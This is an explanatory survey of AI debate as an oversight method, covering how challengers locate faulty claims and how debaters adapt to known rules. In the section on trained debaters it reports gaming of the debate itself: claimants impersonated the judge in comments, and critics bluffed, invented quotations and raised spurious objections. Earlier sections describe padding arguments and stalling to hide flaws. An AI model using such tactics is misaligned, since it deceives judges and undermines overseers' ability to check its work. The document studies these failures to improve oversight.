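The nearest legal equivalent to frozen copies is keeping witnesses apart. Under a rule in *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023*, an American court must, if a party asks, exclude witnesses from the courtroom so that they can't hear one another testify. But a court can't erase a witness's memory, so a witness who returns to the stand knows what the lawyers have already asked and which part of their story is in doubt.

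Courts also give witnesses a chance to explain an inconsistency, since memories change and people misspeak. A frozen copy of the debater answers without knowing why the question matters. The current debater can dispute how the opponent uses that answer, but only in a few hundred characters. The copy's answer is also weaker evidence than testimony, because it shows what the debater meant and the judge must still decide whether the claim is true.

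People can't be copied, so the OpenAI team had to imitate the rule in its own debates. In one version, a debater surprised by its opponent's answer can return to the original statement and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

In another version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If one team suspects that its opponent has changed its meaning, the opponent's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The suspicious team wins if its own partner can tell which of the two answers came from the opponent's partner. One reader pointed out that a guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge would want to make the challenge. Another reader proposed that the suspicious team should win if the opponent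 and the opponent's partner give different answers to a yes-or-no question, but noted that two honest partners might disagree if the question was obscure enough.

Training AI systems under the rule could also be unstable. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies, but the opponent is a copy too. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which a team loses if its members make different moves. They think this game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a strategy.

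The NEXP result, like the original PSPACE result, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. On the map, the challenger has to find two neighbours with the same colour among 10^30 countries. Barnes and Christiano included frozen copies in their later rules, but obfuscated arguments still defeated those rules. The copies can make a claimant commit to what each step means, but the challenger still has to know which step to ask about.

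## How well AI models find the faulty or the deciding claim

The original debate protocol, cross-examination and frozen copies all depend on a challenger that can find the right claim to attack. In 2026, several research groups measured how well AI models can do this. Most of them wanted to debug a model's reasoning and had no opposing debater, but their results give a rough idea of how often a challenger could find the right claim.

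### The hit rate a challenger has to beat

A challenger with no idea where the flaw is can use the weighted draw, which selects a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*, whichever claims are false. A challenger that picks its own target, with a hit rate of *h*, does better than this guarantee if

*h* > 1/*ρ*

The challenger's break-even hit rate is 40 percent for the code release, 26 percent for the majority of 66 papers out of 99, and only 5 percent for a chain of 20 claims that must all be true. The challenger therefore needs the least skill to beat the draw on fragile arguments, where the draw does worst. A challenger that found the false claim in 60 percent of flawed 20-claim chains would expose twelve times as many as the draw, which finds it in 5 percent. With three levels of such chains, it would reach a false statement in 22 percent of debates, compared with one in 8,000 for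 the draw. If the chain is an obfuscated argument, however, the challenger's hit rate falls to 5 percent, the same as the draw's.

A hit rate of 60 percent is an average over many arguments, whereas the guarantee of 1/*ρ* holds for each argument separately. The challenger might find the flaw every time in 60 out of 100 arguments and never in the other 40, in which case repeating the debate would not expose the flaws in those 40.

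### Finding the first error

Researchers usually test whether a model can find the first error in a solution, because later steps can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Strong models do fairly well at this on written proofs. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems and 200 university-level ones, and asked it to identify the first wrong step or mark the proof correct. Judging directly, it was correct on 72 percent of the olympiad proofs and 75 percent of the university ones. A system that gave the same model extra tools reached 81 and 84.5 percent.

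The system works in four stages:

1. The model splits the proof into small steps and records what is known, and what remains to be proved, before and after each one.
2. It gives each small step a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It then examines the earliest step that scores above 0.6, along with a few steps before it.
3. It translates these steps into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.
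4. It compares each translation with the original step, and relies on Lean's result only if the two have the same meaning.

The last stage is necessary because Lean checks only the statement it receives. If the translation adds an assumption that the proof doesn't have, a faulty step can pass. Splitting the proof finely also matters. If a proof derives *b* from *a* and then *c* from *b*, a capable program might prove *c* directly from *a*, leaving an error in *b* undetected.

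These scores also count valid proofs that the model recognised as valid, so they aren't pure hit rates. For example, if half the olympiad proofs were valid and the system got all of those right, its hit rate on the flawed half would be 63 percent.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses proofs in which each step rewrites an expression and cites the equation that justifies the change. Models had more trouble finding an error when the cited equation applied but the result was wrong than when the equation didn't apply. To catch a wrong result, a model has to work out the right one and compare the two, rather than just notice that an equation doesn't apply. Within one class of failures, most models' most common mistake was naming the wrong step as the first error.

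### Using the model's own uncertainty

A challenger can also look for steps that the claimant seems unsure of. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model solve each question 20 times and looked for steps that recur in the solutions with correct answers. Each step's confidence score depends on how well it fits this common pattern, so a step that departs from it gets a low score.

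The researchers checked the scores by hand on 50 wrong solutions from each of two models. The step with the lowest confidence matched the error a person identified in 30 of 50 cases for Phi-4-Reasoning and 40 of 50 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With so few cases, the true rate for the first model could be anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent. The solutions were also short. One question requires finding a magazine's publisher, the year the publisher was founded, and the closest palindrome to that year, so picking one of the three steps at random would find the error a third of the time.

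Asking the models directly worked much less well. In another test on the same kind of question, Liu and colleagues paired first errors with correct steps. Their method gave the error the lower confidence in 62 to 79 percent of pairs, depending on the model. When they instead asked each model whether a step was correct and used the probability it gave to "true", the error scored lower in only about 51 percent of pairs, which is about chance. GPT-5.4's results on proofs suggest that stronger models can judge steps directly. A weaker challenger may do better to solve the problem again several times and attack the point where the claimant's argument departs from those solutions.

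This method requires the other solutions to be mostly right. When Liu and colleagues used the most common answer in place of the correct one, the method lost little accuracy with the DeepSeek model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score fell from 65 to 57 percent (50 is chance), because the most common answers were often wrong.

The method also flags some correct steps as suspect. Between 15 and 22 percent of the steps in the lowest-confidence fifth were correct. That share would probably be higher for a claimant that made few mistakes, because wrong steps were common in these solutions.

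Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, looked for uncertainty by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent the preceding text inside the model and measuring how much the probability of each word changed. In a puzzle about football players who trade positions, a model wrote that one of them was now the left midfielder when it should have written "right". The word "left" was unusually sensitive to these changes. A word's ordinary probability is a poorer guide, because it can be low just because there are several good ways to start a sentence, such as "At the end" and "After the three swaps".

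The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems, with 300 flawed solutions for each combination of model and subject. The most sensitive tenth of the sentences included the first wrong one in 34 to 45 percent of solutions, compared with 15 to 27 percent for the tenth with the least probable words and an expected 10 percent or so for a random tenth. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method found the first error in 32 percent of solutions by gpt-oss-20b and 36 percent by Qwen3.5-27B.

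A challenger's hit rate would be lower than these figures, because it has to choose one sentence. A tenth of a 20-sentence solution is two sentences. If the challenger picked one of those two at random, its hit rate would be between 17 and 23 percent, still well above the 5 percent it would get by picking from all 20 at random.

Wen and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that vary only which steps get checked. On problems where a model's repeated answers disagreed, they had GPT-5.6 inspect a tenth of the sentences in one solution. GPT-5.6 explained any error it found, and the original model then revised its answer. On 100 counting and probability problems, Llama 3.1 got 57 percent right by majority vote. Inspecting the sentences with the least probable words raised this to 60 percent, and inspecting the most sensitive sentences raised it to 70 percent. On 100 precalculus problems,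 the figures were 43, 43 and 51 percent, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance. When GPT-5.6 inspected a fifth of the sentences instead, both methods reached 54 percent on precalculus. Choosing targets well should matter most when the judge can make very few checks.

The best signal for finding a false claim depends on the kind of error. When models wrote biographies of celebrities, sensitivity identified false statements only slightly better than chance. Having the model write each biography several times and checking which statements changed worked much better. A model that has learned a false fact may state it very consistently, so a challenger that looks only for signs of uncertainty could miss it.

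### Failures in long records of work

Errors are harder to locate in the records of AI agents, which mix reasoning with messages, web searches and code. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with 184 failed runs of systems in which several agents cooperate. Their program looks for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right result.

In 126 of these runs, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents, and none of those runs had more than ten steps. The program's best version found the exact step in 46.0 percent of them. A random pick from ten steps would be right 10 percent of the time. In the other 58 runs, from hand-built systems, the best result was 29.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model tested without special tools, found the step in 38.8 percent of the first group and 18.9 percent of the second when simply asked. Even when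 answers within five steps of the right one counted, the program succeeded in only 53 percent of the hand-built runs.

The program first uses the task and the agents' roles to describe what a good run would look like, before it reads the actual run, because an early mistake can make everything that follows look reasonable. It then summarises the run at several levels of detail and labels how the suspicious steps depend on one another, for example whether a step introduces, builds on or corrects an error. For each of the three best candidates, it assesses whether fixing that step would have made the run succeed.

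Rafi and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using GPT-5.4-Mini on the shorter runs. Accuracy fell from 42.0 percent to 31.7 percent without the summaries, 37.3 percent without the dependency labels and 36.5 percent without the description of a good run. A challenger debating a long piece of work might benefit from the same preparation, especially from deciding what a sound argument would contain before reading the claimant's.

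### Challenging the most suspicious sub-claim

The studies so far measure whether a model can find an error, but not what happens when it challenges someone over a suspected error. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a rule very close to attacking the weakest step. One model, the claimant, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims. A second model, acting as both challenger and judge, can accept the argument, reject it, or question the one sub-claim it finds most suspicious. The claimant then defends that sub-claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as trusted only if the second model accepts it and the claimant never changed it.

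In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system marked 77 percent of the answers as trusted. Of those, 84.2 percent were right, compared with 52.2 percent of the rest. This took about three model calls per question.

These percentages imply that the system held back 22 of Sonnet's 46 wrong answers and 24 of its 152 right answers. The same arithmetic gives the following figures for other pairs of models, and for a method with no challenger in which Sonnet answers eight times and the system trusts only unanimous answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

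| Claimant and challenger | Questions | Wrong answers held back | Right answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 48% | 16% |
| The same, with at least one challenge | GPQA | 68% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 95% | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 eight times, no challenger | GPQA | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 61% | 33% |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | HLE | 35% | 31% |
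| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 67% | 77% |

On GPQA, challenges separated right answers from wrong ones, but stricter challengers held back more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Asking Sonnet the same question eight times worked about as well as challenging its answer, but took more calls. The two methods made somewhat different mistakes. On the 54 percent of questions where an answer passed both checks, it was right 96.3 percent of the time.

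On Humanity's Last Exam, the signal almost disappeared when Sonnet challenged Opus and reversed when Haiku challenged Sonnet. When Haiku was the challenger, 15.2 percent of the trusted answers were right, about seven percentage points lower than for the other answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted ones it could not evaluate. Even without knowing the subject, a challenger can notice that one step doesn't follow from another, but it usually needs independent knowledge to notice a false fact.

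The experiments don't show how much the choice of target contributed. They vary the models and whether a challenge is compulsory, but the challenger always targets the most suspicious sub-claim, never a random one for comparison. In the main experiment, it often didn't challenge anything. An answer accepted at once takes two calls and each challenge adds two more, so the average of about three calls means there was fewer than one challenge per question.

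### Finding the claim that matters

A mistake can also be harmless, like the error in the third test report when the other two are correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes instructions for a model that referees mathematical papers. The model should report a mistake only if the conclusion or a later step depends on it, or if repairing it would take a substantial new idea. To follow these instructions, the model has to identify the steps that matter. The evidence that models can do this is weaker than the evidence that they can find errors.

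Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps changed the outcome of a model's reasoning. At each point in a solution to a mathematics problem, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if adding it changed that share by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

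Only about 2 percent of the steps in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were consequential. Other models tried to identify the consequential steps by reading the text. The best one without special training got about a ninth of the highest score that random variation in the measurements would allow.

Training helped, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the half percent of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55 to 60 percent were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8 to 16 percent when it was right. This is encouraging, because a challenger mostly needs to find the important steps in wrong arguments. But in wrong solutions the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to guess. Half a percent is also less than one step in most of these solutions, so the trained models could skip the difficult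 ones, whereas a challenger has to pick a step in every argument.

Du and colleagues' measure also differs from a crux in a debate. A logically essential step can score zero because the model would have worked it out anyway on every attempt. If that step is false, the argument fails, even though the step did not change the conclusion the model was going to reach.

A judge could instead ask the claimant what its answer depends on. Reber and colleagues tested this with forecasts. They counted a question as a crux if a model's forecasts disagreed on it and its answer could have changed the prediction. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read scouting reports on 59 college basketball games and listed the questions it expected its forecasts to disagree about. It then forecast each game nine times, and the researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the actual disagreements.

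To compare the two lists, they took up to 25 questions from each and grouped those with the same meaning. On average, 13.4 percent of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2 percent when they shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. For 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 percent and 70.9 percent.

The shuffle shows how much the lists would overlap if they were two samples of the same questions, so the low figures mean that the model disagreed about different things than it had expected to. They do not show that a random list of questions would have done better than the model's. Before one game, for example, the model asked whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific questions reduced the gap by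 about a third but did not increase the overlap.

Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came closer, with an overlap of 18.8 percent, compared with 25.1 percent after shuffling. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many forecasts. But they count every crux equally, so most of the questions the model missed may have hardly mattered.

*CruxBench* measures how much a question matters using prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. The researchers gave eight models 293 questions from one such market. For each question, a model had to propose a smaller one that would be settled within a set 30-day period. The model's score depended on how far the original question's market price moved between the day before and the day after the smaller question was settled.

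The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a price moving from 50 to about 57 percent. Picking a moment at random in the same period scored 0.007 bits (50 to about 55 percent), and picking the best moment with hindsight scored 0.129 bits (50 to about 71 percent). Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models may do better. No forecaster could reach the hindsight score, because it includes surprises and random price movements.

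Small differences in wording had a large effect. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, the market question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, while the charges four days later moved it by 0.002 bits. A challenger that has found the right topic can still waste a check on a claim whose truth the judge can already guess.

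### Mixing targeted and random challenges

Nearly all of this evidence comes from errors that no debater was trying to hide. Either a model made them while trying to answer correctly, or researchers planted them. Sedoc and colleagues explicitly assume an honest claimant. A dishonest one can choose where to put a false claim and can write it as confidently as the rest. The hit rates in these studies are therefore probably higher than they would be for arguments designed to deceive.

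A challenger can protect itself by choosing at random some of the time. If it uses the weighted draw with probability *m* and picks its own target otherwise, its hit rate is at least

(1 − *m*) × *h* + *m*/*ρ*

Suppose an argument is a chain of 20 claims, one of them false, and a quarter of the challenger's targets are drawn at random (*m* = 0.25). Assume the challenger has a hit rate of 0.6 when it picks its own target, as in the weaker of the two results of Liu and colleagues, although their solutions were shorter. The mixed hit rate is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4625, about 14 percentage points lower than if the challenger picked every target. If the challenger's own picks always miss, the random draws still give a hit rate of 0.0125. The mixture beats a purely random draw exactly when *h* is above 1/*ρ*, the same break-even point as when the challenger picks every target.

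A hit rate of 0.0125 is a quarter of what the pure draw guarantees. The challenger would need 239 debates to have a 95 percent chance of catching such a claimant, compared with 59 under the pure draw.

The random share becomes more useful when the debate is repeated, because a challenger that always trusts its suspicions may keep attacking the same sound claim. Suppose that, out of 100 flawed chains, the challenger would always pick the false claim in 60 and never in the other 40. The expected number of flawed chains exposed is then:

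| Debates per chain | Always targeted | One quarter random | Always random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 46 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 62 | 23 |
| 10 | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 69 | 64 |

If the judge is reliable and remembers its earlier checks, no claim needs to be examined twice. The challenger could then attack its main suspect in the first debate and pick randomly from the unchecked claims in later ones. This would expose about 79 of the 100 chains in ten debates.

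## How debaters adapt to a rule they know

A debater in training plays many debates under the same selection rule and learns to do whatever wins under it. If a challenger tends to attack certain kinds of step, the claimant can learn to put its false claims elsewhere. Before AI debate existed, economists modeled a similar problem, in which a listener can check only part of what a speaker says and the speaker knows how the listener will decide what to check.

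### Checking one fact

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on several facts. The speaker knows them all, but the listener can check only one. Someone caught lying loses nothing except the request, so a speaker with a bad case will always claim to have a good one. The listener commits to a rule in advance, and the best rule leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

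One of their examples has the same structure as the test reports in the code release. Suppose everyone agrees that claim 1 is true, so the release is safe if at least two of the three reports are correct. Suppose also that all eight combinations of correct and incorrect reports are equally likely. The claimant names two reports it says are correct, and the judge tosses a coin to choose which one to check. If at least two reports are correct, the claimant always wins. If only one is correct, the claimant names it and an incorrect one, and wins half the time. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one correct report, so the judge is wrong with probability 3/8 × 1/2, or 18.75 percent.

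If the judge always checked the report that the claimant named first, a claimant with even one correct report would name it first and win every time. The judge would then be wrong 37.5 percent of the time. Under the best rule without a coin toss, the judge ignores the third report and accepts the release if the claimant can show that either of the other two is correct. The judge is then wrong 25 percent of the time.

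No rule can beat the coin toss, as a comparison of three releases shows. In the safe one, only the first and second reports are correct. In the two unsafe ones, only the first or only the second is correct. If the judge rejects the argument for the safe release, that is a mistake. If the judge accepts it after checking the first report, the same argument also works for the unsafe release whose first report is correct. If the judge accepts it after checking the second report, it also works for the other unsafe release. The chances of a mistake in the three cases therefore add up to at least 1. There are three such groups, one for each pair of correct reports, and each unsafe release in them belongs to two groups. The chances of a mistake across all eight combinations therefore add up to at least 1.5, which is what the coin toss achieves.

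A random check isn't always best. Suppose the judge should accept if two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. If the judge checks one score at random against the claim, the decision is wrong 25 percent of the time, because every case the judge should reject gets through on half of the checks. The judge does better to let the claimant choose which score to show and accept only if it is at least 2/3. That rule is wrong 16.7 percent of the time.

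A fixed rule works badly when one fact means little without the other. In another example, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradicted each other, and the judge can question only one of them. Each witness named one of ten dates, and all 100 pairs are equally likely, so knowing one date doesn't show whether the other is different. If the judge asks the lawyer for both dates and checks one at random, the judge decides wrongly in 5 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent under the best fixed rule.

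*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment that varied who chose the fact to check. In it, 192 people played 30 rounds of a card game. One player saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and reported them to the other player. The second player saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand, which was good if the cards added up to at least 11. In half of the sessions, the second player chose which card to see; in the other half, the first player did. In theory, both versions allow equally good decisions. The best rule accepts a hand only if one of its cards is 7 or higher. This rule is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible hands.

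First players lied about more than 80 percent of bad hands in both versions. When they chose the card, they showed the higher one 96 percent of the time, and it contradicted their claim in fewer than 4 percent of the hands they said were good. When second players chose, the card contradicted the claim 30 percent of the time. Second players caught more lies this way but earned about the same in both versions, because those who saw only the first player's higher card were more sceptical of middling values. These players knew how likely each hand was, but a judge reading an unfamiliar argument may not know how sceptical to be.

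### Checks that depend on the claim

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, ask when one check is enough for the listener to learn everything. They describe a firm that wants to know a programmer's total skill in mathematics and coding but can test only one of the two. The programmer wants to appear as skilled as possible.

Suppose a candidate's true scores are 0.8 in mathematics and 0 in coding, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the firm tests one skill at random and gives a total score of zero to anyone it catches lying, the candidate gains by claiming a coding score of 1. Half the time, the firm tests mathematics, confirms the 0.8 and believes the total is 1.8. The candidate's average score is then 0.9, compared with 0.8 for honesty.

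The firm can remove this incentive by testing each skill with a probability equal to its share of the claimed total. A candidate who claims 0.8 and 1 takes the mathematics test with probability 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, and so averages 0.8/1.8 × 1.8 = 0.8. The candidate gains nothing from this lie or any other, because claiming more for a skill makes the firm more likely to test it. Carroll and Egorov prove that no other probabilities work when the skills are added together.

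The candidate can even set the odds of each test. Someone who would score 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding asks for a 75 percent chance of the mathematics test. If the firm gives that test and measures 0.6, it infers from the three-to-one odds that the coding score is 0.2.

The method fails when the job requires both skills, so that only the lower score matters. Suppose one candidate scores 1 in mathematics and 0 in coding, and another scores the reverse. Both would like to claim 1 in each. The firm would have to test coding every time to deter the first and mathematics every time to deter the second. The same problem arises with an argument in which every step must be true, so a judge with one check and no challenger can't make the claimant honest. If only the higher score matters, the problem is easy, because the firm can always test the skill that the candidate says is better.

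### Adding an informed opponent

*Debates and Decisions*, an earlier paper by Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), adds a second speaker. Each of five facts favours one of two sides, and the listener wants to choose the side that most of them favour. Both debaters know all the facts and can't lie, but each can reveal only facts in its own favour. The listener has time for two facts in total.

Under the best rules, the listener is wrong in 4 of the 32 possible cases if one debater reveals both facts, in 5 if both debaters speak at the same time, and in 3 if one replies to the other. In one of the best rules for replies, the second debater wins only by giving the right kind of answer:

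| Fact the first debater reveals | Facts that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five facts have equal weight, but neither fact 1 nor fact 3 counts as an answer to the other. A debater that replies to fact 1 with fact 3 effectively admits that fact 2 does not support its side, so the listener learns about more facts than the debaters state.

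People seem to follow a similar convention. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in one of four other cities. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21 percent chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. A city's location has no bearing on how much its evidence counts, but the students preferred to answer the evidence from Bangkok with evidence from the nearest city.

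The listener can avoid all mistakes if the first debater may make claims without proving them. The first debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the second debater wins only by showing that one of them is not. This is a small version of single-step checking, and it needs only one proof. It works because the second debater knows every fact. When neither debater can find the false claim, the listener must again choose what to check without help.

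### Padding an argument and hiding its flaw

A claimant that expects a uniform draw can add true claims to protect a false one. Suppose claim 1 of the code release is false. The claimant replaces claim 2, that the first test report is correct, with ten claims about separate tests, all of which must be true for the report to be correct. The argument now has 13 claims, and the chance that a uniform draw picks claim 1 falls from 25 percent to 7.7 percent.

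The weighted draw is much harder to dilute this way. A mistake in one of the ten new claims can overturn the conclusion only if another report is also wrong, so the challenger can give the ten claims no weight and put a weight of 1 on each of claims 1, 3 and 4. The sensitivity rises from 2.5 to 3, and the guaranteed hit rate falls only from 40 to 33 percent. If the parties had set the limit at 2.5, the claimant would lose before anyone checked a claim.

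Padding does more damage to a chain in which every step must be true. Lengthening the chain from 4 steps to 20 cuts the guaranteed hit rate from 25 to 5 percent, and only the limit on sensitivity prevents this. In prover-estimator debate, padding also makes the challenger's task harder. The exponential factor in the proof's bound on the challenger's size grows from 4,096 with 4 sub-claims to about 550 billion with 13.

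A challenger that picks its own target can ignore the padding, but the claimant may learn to predict its choice. Suppose an argument contains a calculation and an expert judgement, and the claimant must falsify one of them. Checking a false calculation always exposes it, while checking a false judgement exposes it only half the time. If the challenger always checks the same one, the claimant will falsify the other and never lose.

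The challenger's best policy is to check the judgement two-thirds of the time and the calculation one-third of the time. It then catches the claimant in a third of debates, whether the judgement or the calculation is false. Checking each equally often would catch only a quarter, because the claimant would always falsify the judgement. The challenger therefore has to check more often where its checks work less well. A challenger that had practised only on accidental errors might instead learn to favour calculations, because its checks on them would succeed more often. Drawing some targets at random, as in the mixed rule, limits how much a claimant can gain from predicting the rest.

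### Asking the same question again

A debater can also try to keep the debate from reaching a claim the judge can check. In one version of the OpenAI team's rules, both debaters proposed where to continue and a random draw decided between them. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could then ask the same question every time it won the draw, so the debate might never end.

They responded with "recursion payments", which make a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay:

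- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, it chooses where the debate continues.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

If the deduction is 0.02 points per round, for example, a debater that stalls for ten rounds loses 0.2 points. A very small deduction does little to discourage stalling, but a large one discourages honest objections. If each level took away 0.05 points, an honest debater would lose 0.15 points by pursuing a flaw through three levels, and would do better to ignore any flaw worth less than that.

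The payments don't help an honest debater find the flaw. Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten levels, and the challenger has an even chance of choosing the right branch at each one. If exposing the flaw is worth 1 point, the challenger can expect to gain about 0.001 points by going through all ten levels, but would lose 0.2 points even with the smaller payment. It would therefore score better by stopping early, which leaves the flaw unexposed.

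A dishonest debater that is also willing to pay still wins half of the draws. If the honest debater needs to choose the branch at three levels in a row, it has only a one in eight chance of winning all three draws.

### What trained debaters learned to do

Some early designs for training debaters did not use a selection rule. In a plan from the AI company Anthropic (2023), the judge evaluates the entire argument rather than a single crux. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports on debaters that learned by arguing about short stories against copies of themselves. The judge could see only the passages of a story that the debaters quoted, so the debaters decided what it could check.

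The Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows in more detail what debaters learn. A frozen judge read each mathematics solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The claimant's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The critic could attack any part of the solution.

Without a critic, the claimant learned to write comments posing as the judge or an opponent. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the claimant did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

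The critic adapted as well. Its standard instructions were to look for a single error that changed the outcome, in effect attacking the deciding claim, and to concede if the solution was correct. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It learned to point out steps that the claimant had skipped or not justified, and to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. A critic instructed not to concede ended up behaving the same way. A rule about which claim to attack will probably have little effect if the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer is wrong.

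When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the claimant of misreading the question. Letting the claimant reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

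In a separate test, they trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward but never showing it those answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. Even a challenger that knows an answer is wrong may therefore earn more reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses than by explaining the error.

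Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which another team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The critic again chose what to attack. The claimant's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model was already too good at solving and judging these problems, which led the other team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, pieces of words).

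Two other projects tested debate without training the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures how well a weaker model can label answers as right or wrong, since a developer could use such labels as rewards. It covers 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with five pairings of debater and judge. The critic decided whether to agree with the claimant's answer and what to criticise. Adding a critic to a debate in which only the claimant spoke raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked what it said.

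Further replies had no measurable effect in that study, but they helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that critics who weren't trained to win debates bluff less, so the claimant has less to correct.

The other project, by Arcadia Alignment, found little benefit from choosing the most damaging of ten critiques. Its procedure searches for the proposal that does best against the strongest critique. The group considers success in this test necessary but not sufficient evidence that training would work. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in early experiments that a critic that did not learn alongside the claimant was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because a claimant has far less opportunity to exploit a fixed critic by picking the best of ten attempts than over a long training run.

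These experiments with AI models compared debates with and without a critic, or changed the critic's instructions, the judge or the number of replies. None varied who chose the claim to challenge, so they don't show whether critics would bluff less if the claim were picked at random, or whether claimants would learn to pad their arguments.

Debaters also have to learn what the judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, neither debater knows the judge's standards at the start, and each debate reveals only the verdict. They show that in some cases debaters who try to beat each other can never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater that only wants to win has no reason to make the argument from which both sides would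 learn the most.

Mistaken verdicts make learning harder still. For some problems, cooperating debaters need to make only *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but if the judge is wrong in *k* debates, they make at least a constant multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each attempt, *k* wrong labels eventually lead to little more than *k* mistakes.

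## What a challenge does to sound arguments and to the judge

Every check on a true claim gives the judge a chance to reject it by mistake. If the judge does this 5 percent of the time and rejects the whole argument after one failed check, ten checks will lead the judge to reject 40 percent of sound arguments (1 − 0.95^10). Changing who picks the claim doesn't avoid this, because every claim in a sound argument is true.

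The 40 percent figure assumes the mistakes are independent, but they may cluster. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that AI models write to check the work of AI agents. For each model, 88 to 96 percent of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every case on their task, right or wrong. Suppose one reviewer in twenty rejects everything and the rest never make mistakes. A claimant checked ten times by the same reviewer loses 5 percent of the time, while one checked by a new reviewer each time still loses 40 percent of the time.

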